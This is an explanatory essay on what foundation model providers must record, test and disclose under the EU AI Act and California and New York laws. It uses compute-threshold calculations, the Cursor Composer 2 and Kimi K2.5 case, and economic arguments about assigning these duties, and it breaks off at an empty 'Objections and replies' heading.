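# What foundation model providers must record, test and disclose: model provenance, training data and red teaming

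## How foundation models are made, supplied and documented

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that other people then adapt to many different uses. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. EU law calls these models general-purpose AI models. The provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, though the legal definition also covers other cases. Companies that train the model further, build it into software or run it for their own customers are downstream parties. They far outnumber providers, mostly because of the cost of development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

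Under this arrangement, the provider holds most of the knowledge about a model, including which earlier models it was built from, what data it was trained on and how it behaved when testers tried to make it misbehave. Everyone else depends on what the provider recorded and is willing, or obliged, to share. Voluntary disclosure has been limited. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by university researchers, gave 13 large AI companies an average score of 40 out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by the same researchers, called the entire industry opaque about its training data. By then, the European Union and California had passed laws requiring some of this disclosure.

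### From data to product

Bengio and colleagues describe six stages in making an AI system: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a system, release, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and different firms can carry them out. Kimi K2.5 is a useful example to follow through these stages because Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released it in January 2026, and a popular American product was using it by March.

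Training data is the text, images, video and other material from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the open internet, and developers and hired data workers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. It is measured in tokens, each roughly a fragment of a word or a small piece of an image. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot started with its earlier model, Kimi K2, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The report's table of training stages gives the kinds of data (image captions, video, screenshots, long documents) and the number of tokens per stage. It lists no websites, books or licences, so readers cannot tell from it whether a particular newspaper archive or medical forum was included.

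In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after its mistakes. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network; Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion of them. This stage produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Nobody can recover the full training texts by inspecting the weights, although statistical tests sometimes recover traces of them. So usually only the people who ran the training can say with confidence what data they used.

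Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to make it better at a task or change how it behaves. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Some of the material at every stage may be synthetic data, which is generated by software, very often another AI model. In a related practice called distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to produce a highly capable student. Both practices make record-keeping harder, because an entry that just reads "synthetic" omits which model wrote the text and what that model had learned from its own training data. The quantities are no longer small. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence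 reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens to pre-train its K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Kimi despite the name.

A provider can release the finished model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The provider can then watch how people use the model, and can change or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for download, as Moonshot did under a permissive licence. Anyone can then run, study and modify the model, but the provider cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

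Downloading a model's weights reveals little about its data. The chip maker NVIDIA offers Kimi K2.5 on its own platform, so it has all the weights. But its model page, *Kimi-K2.5* (2026), repeats Moonshot's token count for the training data and lists the labelling method for that data, and everything about the test data, as "Undisclosed". On the same page, NVIDIA makes users responsible for integrating the model safely.

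The next company in the chain was Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Its researchers compared candidate base models on internal tests of coding knowledge and chose Kimi K2.5. They continued its pre-training on a data mix that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in the product. A hosting company, Fireworks AI, ran the model for them during the reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 on Cursor's own benchmark and the resulting model, Composer 2, scores 61.3. The benchmark measures coding ability, not safety, but a change this large is a reason to doubt that Moonshot's test results for Kimi K2.5 describe the model Cursor's customers use.

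Those customers did not at first know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, because Cursor's launch announcement in March 2026 did not mention it. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that a developer routed the tool's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and found the base model's name in the model identifier. Cursor confirmed it within hours, and an executive said that about a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". The technical report that followed names the base model. The developer's discovery was lucky, because Cursor's previous model had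 blocked this kind of interception and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

Some developers publish nearly everything about their models. The Olmo 3 release includes what its makers call the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through training), data point and dependency. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that this lets researchers trace a model's reasoning back to the original training data. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code. The release is slightly less complete for the later training stages, where the team points to pipelines that can regenerate the data. These projects show that full disclosure is technically possible at a fairly large scale (the biggest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters). They are weaker evidence that a company with commercial secrets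 and licensed content could do the same. Developers that release model weights may also disclose little else. Stanford HAI names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as influential developers of open models that are nonetheless quite opaque.

### What each party can see

Researchers describe these arrangements in supply-chain terms. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs to the other's AI work, and call the recipient downstream. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations drawn from some 13,000 public documents, from chip makers and data annotators through cloud companies and model providers to application builders and end users. Many are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, so the map looks more like a network than a chain. It is incomplete because private deals do not appear in public documents,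 so a regulator could not use it to determine which products rest on a given model.

Knowledge about a foundation model is split among its developers, the firms that adapt it and its final users. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable, but they work closest to where harm happens. Final users understand their own situation best but may not know about problems others found earlier in the supply chain. Each firm can also add its own system prompt, a standing text that steers the model's answers, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation sees only the prompts it wrote.

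In a hypothetical case, a provider pre-trains a model on web pages, including a health forum whose members tell each other to stop taking blood thinners for a week before having a tooth out. A software firm fine-tunes the model on appointment letters and sells it to clinics as a chatbot. One clinic puts the chatbot on its website. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks how to prepare for an extraction, the chatbot repeats the forum's advice, and the patient has a stroke.

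The provider had the forum pages but had never heard of the clinic. The software firm knew that its customers were clinics but could not inspect the data. The clinic knew that many of its patients took such drugs but had no particular reason to doubt the chatbot on this point. It also could not realistically have built its own model. Health organisations have the confidential data that general models lack, but *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, costs over $100 million.

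Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the party supposed to manage a risk may not learn of it. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, a supplier may not know about it, or it may arise only when components from several suppliers interact. I think the distinction matters a good deal because the remedies differ. Disclosure rules help only when someone knows about a risk and is withholding it. Finding an unknown risk requires testing, and if the risk comes from the combination of components, the finished chatbot has to be tested.

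### Three senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the patient's stroke has at least three meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in the 1960s, but people arguing about AI still tend to mix them up.

Causal responsibility is about what contributed to the harm. Here the provider, the software firm and the clinic all contributed, because the patient might have been fine if any of them had acted differently. This is hard to prove, since the forum was a tiny part of the trillions of training tokens and the model may have learned the same advice elsewhere.

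Role responsibility is what a party ought to do because of its position. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says a party should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. On that view, the provider should check the pre-training data, and the software firm and the clinic should check what the chatbot tells patients about their medicines.

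Legal liability determines who pays or faces a penalty, and it can differ from the other two. A court might find that the provider owes nothing because it could not have foreseen this use, even though the problem began in its data. The clinic might have to compensate the patient for a fault it had no means of discovering. Reed and colleagues note that liability for machines that fail is not absolute, and depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions someone took.

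Most duties in this field are role responsibilities, which a provider must meet in advance, whether or not anyone comes to harm. But the documents a provider produces to meet them may later become evidence in a liability dispute, so its lawyers have reason to care what they contain.

### Recording, testing and disclosing

Discussions of "transparency" often conflate the separate duties to record, test and disclose. Recording means keeping an account of where a model and its data came from: the parent models, the sources, the terms on which the provider obtained them and the processing they went through. Testing here mainly means red teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model fail or behave harmfully. Disclosing means telling somebody else what the provider recorded or found.

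With a good record of the training data, the provider could have looked up whether the forum was in it once someone thought to check, and dropped it from the next training run. But the record probably would not have revealed the problem, because nobody reads fifteen trillion tokens. Testers who posed as patients and asked about their medicines might well have found the bad advice, though not its source. The provider could also easily have told the software firm that it had not tested the model on medication questions, which might have led the firm to run such tests or block such questions.

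A company can meet one of these duties and neglect another. Cursor knew which model it had started from and had benchmarked it with some care, but did not mention the model at launch. Gaps in published documents are harder to interpret, because when a field reads "Undisclosed", an outsider cannot tell whether the developer is withholding the information or never recorded it.

What a provider should disclose also depends on the audience. Public disclosures reach patients, journalists and copyright owners, but also competitors and attackers. A regulator can receive confidential material and ask follow-up questions, provided it has staff who can understand the answers. Downstream parties mostly want to know what the model is bad at and what the licence allows, and a provider can share this under contract. In the clinic case, the provider might tell the public that health forums were among the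 sources, and give the regulator the full list of sites and the red-team transcripts. The software firm needs to know about the model's known failures on medical questions before it releases its product.

The documents that now carry this information, including the long system cards that providers publish with new models, descend from two research proposals of 2018. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to set questions about why and how its creators made it, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models, so that developers, prospective users and regulators could compare them on fairness and suitability as well as accuracy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) recounts that training data was one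 of the original model card's nine headings. It also reports a worry that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

Several laws now build on these practices. The European Commission, on its *AI Act* page, describes the EU AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform downstream parties and publish a summary of their training content. It also requires adversarial testing for systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or reach bring extra duties. Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. In the United States, California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they trained on. The state's SB 53, enacted in 2025,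 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model.

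## Who counts as the provider

Most of these duties apply only to companies with a particular legal status. In EU law, the term is "provider". California and New York use "developer", and the definitions differ enough that a company can have duties in one place and none in another.

### The European test

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

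A firm first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. These are hard to measure, so the Commission chose a proxy that developers can estimate. It treats a model as general-purpose, as an indication only, if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and a model below the threshold can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

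The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²², according to the comparison in law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. Many models still exceed the final threshold. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

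For an ordinary language model, the guidelines approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model.

It also falls short of the second threshold by a factor of about fourteen. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models in capability, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training finishes. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it cannot rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk. Bertuzzi (2026),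 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months and described the figure as outdated. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

The calculation is less certain for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. For Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters and roughly 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, far above the systemic-risk threshold. But the model activates only about 32 billion parameters for any one token, and counting the operations it performs, which is the guidelines' general method, gives about 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the lower figure, as would generating any synthetic data that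 Moonshot kept private (the Commission counts even discarded samples), so an outsider cannot be sure of the total.

The answer matters to Moonshot because the Act's open-source exemption does not apply above the systemic-risk threshold. Below it, a provider that releases a model openly need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or downstream firms or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. The Commission's reason for keeping these two duties is that open weights do not necessarily reveal much about the training data.

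The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires large companies to negotiate separate terms once they pass a certain number of users, but it may include proportionate safety restrictions. The provider may not charge for the model indirectly, for example by hosting it exclusively on a site that users pay for or that shows them advertisements, but it may sell optional support.

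"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Offering it through an API, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot built on the model counts. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service the firm sells to others or affects people's rights. Research and prototyping before release do not count. Providers based outside the EU are also covered. If such a provider clearly and unequivocally rules out use in the EU, but another firm builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the second firm becomes the provider.

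The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and adds new prohibitions, but it changes only one article in the chapter on general-purpose models, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from three days after the amendments took effect, still gives 10²³ as the current threshold.

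### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens, a lot of text for a small company, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹), or 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which is one five-hundredth of that threshold. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, only the amount of data matters. To exceed the threshold, the company would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion.

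A modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it must use a fallback threshold: a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ for systemic-risk models. In this example the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the firm would reach at roughly 700 billion tokens. A modifier can therefore face a threshold seven times lower because its supplier did not disclose the compute, which seems odd under a law meant to increase transparency.

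A firm that does cross the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used for it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, though, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the original provider of a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, but a third party that significantly changes that model appears to be subject to the rules for its changes straight away.

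The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test at first, but Composer 2 probably does. If the Kimi base took about a quarter of the total compute, as the Cursor executive said, Cursor spent about three times as much compute as the base took, or nine times the test's threshold. Some of that may not count, because the guidelines exclude compute spent on evaluations and exploratory research, but the margin is large. Combined with the lower estimate for Kimi K2.5, the executive's figure would put Composer 2 at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, above the systemic-risk threshold, although "a quarter" is a round number and the base estimate is rough.

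A weakness of the test is that it measures how much training a modifier did, not what the training was for. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The underlying criterion of significant change could in principle cover this, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines reads more narrowly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third threshold.

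California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would instead have set a fixed threshold, covering any fine-tune of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. For an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the European and Californian thresholds are nearly the same. For one trained with 10²⁷, the European threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶, while the Californian one would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵. The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger.

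### Developers in California and New York

The states' frontier laws cover firms that train a model, whether or not they sell it under their own name. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who "trained or initiated the training of" a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That threshold is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thousand times its basic one. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenues above $500 million.

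The 10²⁶ figure includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is unclear how this applies to a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. On a literal reading, the firm has trained a model whose cumulative compute exceeds the threshold. A narrower reading, which counts only the firm's own training, better fits a law written for a handful of very large companies. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to these definitions, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Outsiders mostly cannot do this at present because providers do not have to publish their compute.

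New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now largely matches SB 53. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York and, according to IRMI, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version first signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced this with a revenue test. The final act also exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

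California's AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries, is much wider and has no compute threshold. Goodwin notes that it applies to generative AI systems and services made available since January 2022. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies such a system for public use, and substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance. The firm that sold clinics a fine-tuned chatbot would probably have to provide a summary in California but have no obligations as a model provider in the EU.

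### Hard cases

The table applies these definitions to parties that are not typical AI companies. It covers only whether each party counts as the provider or developer of a model or, under AB 2013, of a generative AI system.

| Party | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner below one third | No | Probably not | Usually, if the public can use the result |
| Distiller training a new model | Yes, above 10²³ | Only above 10²⁶ | Yes, if the public can use it |
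| Merger of two open-weight models | Unclear | Probably not | Probably, if the public can use it |
| Hosting platform | No | No | Probably not |
| Publisher of datasets only | No | No | No |

In the EU, nobody has to publish an account of a small fine-tuner's data, because the original provider never saw it and the fine-tuner does not count as a provider. This gap matters because a few thousand bad fine-tuning examples can affect a medical chatbot more than the same number of bad pages among trillions of pre-training tokens. Separate rules will apply if the finished product is a high-risk AI system, but the 2026 amendments postponed them until at least December 2027.

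A firm that distils a new student model is an ordinary provider if the student passes 10²³ operations. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, so a student can inherit much of a frontier model's ability and stay far below 10²⁵. The main remedy is designation by the Commission. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a thousand of a teacher's answers stays far below the one-third line and has no provider duties. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a provision on distillation in New York's original text. It covered smaller models with capabilities similar to a larger one if their compute cost more than $5 million. The definition that takes effect in 2027 relies on 10²⁶ operations instead.

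Merging is harder to classify. Averaging the weights of two open models involves almost no training, so the modification seems to fall below any threshold. But for the systemic-risk test, the guidelines require adding up the compute used for both parents. Merging two models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would produce a model of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold although neither parent was. The guidelines leave unclear whether the second parent's compute also counts as part of the "modification" of the first, and the Commission ought to settle this. If it does count, anyone who merges two models of similar size becomes a provider; if it does not, the result may be a systemic-risk model with no provider responsible for it.

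Models on hosting platforms are less likely to lack a responsible provider. When a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company runs, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. The exception is a model that a hobbyist uploads outside any commercial activity. Arguably, nobody has placed that model on the market, so neither the uploader nor the platform has any duties.

Dataset publishers have no obligations as providers, even if many models are trained on their data. The closest EU rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information they will share, but it exempts components released under an open-source licence. The public therefore depends on each model provider to describe the dataset accurately. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity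 College Dublin, found that most providers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they used. A short rule requiring large dataset publishers to label versions and sources would not fix that omission, but it would make a correct citation much more useful.

In the last case, the provider is known but it is unclear how many models it has. AIAL reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as a single model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that under the stricter 2025 draft, a provider's modification of its own model would have created a distinct model, with its own documents, if it used more than a third of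 the original model's training compute. Orrick notes that the final text applies the one-third threshold only to modifications by other firms.

Even if the two versions are one model, a summary must cover each of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary template, two versions can share a summary only if its content would be identical for both, and the summary must name each version. If Sol was trained on additional data, OpenAI had to either publish a separate summary of that data or update the existing one, and only a minor update could wait, for up to six months. AIAL plans to treat the two as separate models, partly because it considers both to pose systemic risk. That is a weaker reason than a difference in training data, since neither the guidelines nor the FAQ makes the number of summaries depend on systemic risk. Only OpenAI can say whether the training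 data differed.

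## Arguments for and against placing the duties on providers

The laws described above put most of the duties on the firm that trained the model. The main argument for this is about cost:

1. Whoever can learn of a risk and reduce it most cheaply should do so.
2. Only the provider knows which data and earlier models went into its model, and only the provider has full access to the model itself.
3. Downstream parties cannot reconstruct that knowledge at a reasonable cost.

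The provider should therefore record where its model came from, test it and disclose what it finds. This argument is strong for some risks and weak for others.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The idea that the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost should act comes from legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, rather than try to prevent every accident. One way to do this is to make that party, the "cheapest cost avoider", bear the cost of an accident, which gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

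Suppose 1,000 firms deploy products built on a model that may have a dangerous fault. The provider could test for the fault once for $100,000. If each deployer ran its own test for $5,000, they would spend $5 million in total. At these prices, the provider's test is cheaper if the model has more than 20 deployers.

If the law leaves testing to deployers, nobody may test at all. Suppose a fault in a model would cause $1,000 of expected harm through each of 1,000 deployers, or $1 million in total. That harm would easily justify a $100,000 test by the provider. But no single deployer would pay $5,000 for its own test to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, even if it had to compensate everyone its product harmed.

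However, an independent laboratory could also test a model once, at low cost, and share the result. The provider's advantage is that it can search the training data, test the model without its safeguards, and retrain it if the test finds a problem. This advantage is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can test the weights, though they usually can't search the training data.

Suppose one clinic connects its chatbot to an old patient database in which "MS" stands for morphine sulphate, and the model interprets it as magnesium sulphate. Testing the model alone would not reveal this error. The provider would have to reproduce the clinic's whole system, and the other 999 as well to catch similar problems elsewhere. At $20,000 each, that would cost $20 million. The clinic or its software supplier could check its own system for $5,000, so the deployer is the cheapest cost avoider for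 this risk. The argument applies to each risk separately, and does not support making providers answer for everything that goes wrong with their models.

Disclosure by the provider still helps in such cases. If a good account of the provider's tests cut the cost of each deployer's own check from $5,000 to $3,000, the deployers would save $2 million in total. Reed and colleagues also favour dividing responsibility according to each party's knowledge, control, ability to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. They consider it legally incoherent to hold one firm wholly responsible when several contributed.

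The claim that the provider knows the data is weaker when the provider starts from another company's model. Cursor could describe the code it added to Kimi K2.5, but it could not list the sources of Moonshot's 30 trillion tokens unless Moonshot disclosed them.

Calabresi's principle also does not by itself require the duties in these laws, since a legislature could apply it by making providers pay for harm afterwards and letting them decide what to record and test. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, to be the main form of governance for now, and gives a qualified defence of the negligence standard. There are still reasons to impose some duties in advance. An injured patient would struggle to show that a provider had been careless with its data if the provider kept no records, and some accidents could cost more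 than a provider can pay.

### Hidden quality and voluntary disclosure

A separate argument is that buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad ("lemons") and worth $4,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 will not sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $4,000.

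A software firm can test a model's coding ability in an afternoon, but it cannot easily find out whether the provider removed bad medical advice from the training data or had permission to use that data. Because buyers mostly cannot check such things, a provider that spends money on them may not be able to charge more for its model, and so has less reason to do so.

Economic theory also suggests why good sellers might solve this problem without a law. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie, but may say nothing. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty.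 The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes the result for a group of firms. The best firm discloses, which makes the rest look worse, so the second best discloses too, and so on.

An average score of 40 out of 100 for transparency suggests that this does not work very well for foundation models. If it did, every provider with respectable data would describe it unprompted, and a legal duty would add little. Part of the reason is that Grossman assumed anyone could check the seller's statement afterwards at no cost. Buyers can check apples this way, but not trillions of tokens of training data. He also assumed that the seller knew the truth, but a provider may have kept no record, so a customer who sees a blank field cannot draw Grossman's conclusion.

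Providers also have more than one audience. CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that silence can be safest when a firm is unsure what its audience wants. If a provider announced that it had trained on a million recent novels, it might attract customers who want good prose, but the novelists might sue. Most of the novelists are not customers, and neither are the clinic's patients, so their concerns have little effect on the price.

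Competition can also discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that even a high-quality firm may stay silent when disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which pushes prices down for everyone.

Grossman suggested that sellers could offer a warranty when quality is hard to describe. Few drivers can judge how well a factory built their car, but they can see when it breaks down, and a manufacturer confident in its work can promise to pay if it does. AI developers have generally declined to offer such warranties. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing*, an undated comparison of the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, found that all five supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed warranties of quality. Four limited their liability to the price paid or to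 $200 or less.

By Grossman's reasoning, customers should take such terms as a bad sign. But he assumed that the chance of a breakdown depended only on the seller's quality. With a foundation model it also depends on what the customer does, so a full warranty would make the provider insure careless customers. A good provider might refuse to offer one for that reason, so customers can infer little about its model from the refusal.

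A disclosure law can discourage testing if it covers only what a provider already knows. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that customers would pay $100 for a model they know to be safe, $40 for one they know to be unsafe and $70 for one that nobody has tested. If the law makes providers publish every result, a provider that tests will get $100 or $40, which averages $70. Without testing, it would get the same $70 and save the cost of the test. Without the law, it could publish good results and withhold bad ones, which gives it some reason to test. The example leaves out the benefit of finding and fixing faults, but it is still a fairly strong reason to combine a duty to disclose with a duty to test.

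### Many hands

Even when one party could clearly have prevented a harm most cheaply, it may be hard to hold anyone to account. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues found new versions of all four in machine learning.

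Nissenbaum was mostly thinking of software that one organisation assembled and sold. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI products now depend on several organisations, each of which still controls its own component while the product is running. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those firms deal with, but not much further. They conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both a model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably.

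This is a reason for providers to disclose more and a reason to doubt any risk assessment that a provider makes alone. Cobbe and colleagues do not think documents like model cards solve the problem, because these describe one stage of the work and contain little about how the firms connect. Their suggestions include "know your customer" checks, which banks already use, so that providers learn what their customers intend to do.

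They also help explain why deployers do not simply demand the information in their contracts, a question the cost argument raises. A large provider depends little on any one customer, whose whole product may depend on the provider. Providers can therefore insist on standard terms that let them change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for the results. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act for making some customers answer for training and testing that only the provider could control. The final Act partly meets this criticism by giving model providers duties of their own.

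People in the industry tend to think responsibility lies with someone else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and other practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. One who worked on general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought the client who deployed the service was responsible for bias. Even a technical lead close to the end of the chain, whose company made virtual-reality software for the defence industry, was glad to have programme managers as a buffer between him and the users.

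The sample is small, and the authors found some participants through existing contacts, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. It does make it more plausible that each party in a chain can sincerely expect another to deal with a problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find the point of failure. *No One to Blame* (2026) also lists gaps between organisations among 20 obstacles to holding anyone accountable for AI.

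A law that names the provider in advance ensures that at least one firm has to answer questions, but it may not change much inside that firm. Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed saw ethics documentation as low-status work, and one team had given its first model card to a contractor. But one engineer had looked through a client's video data herself and seen garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. Her team put off the project until the client gave up. Keeping a record of the data probably does more good if the people building the model have to look at the data themselves.

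### Objections and replies

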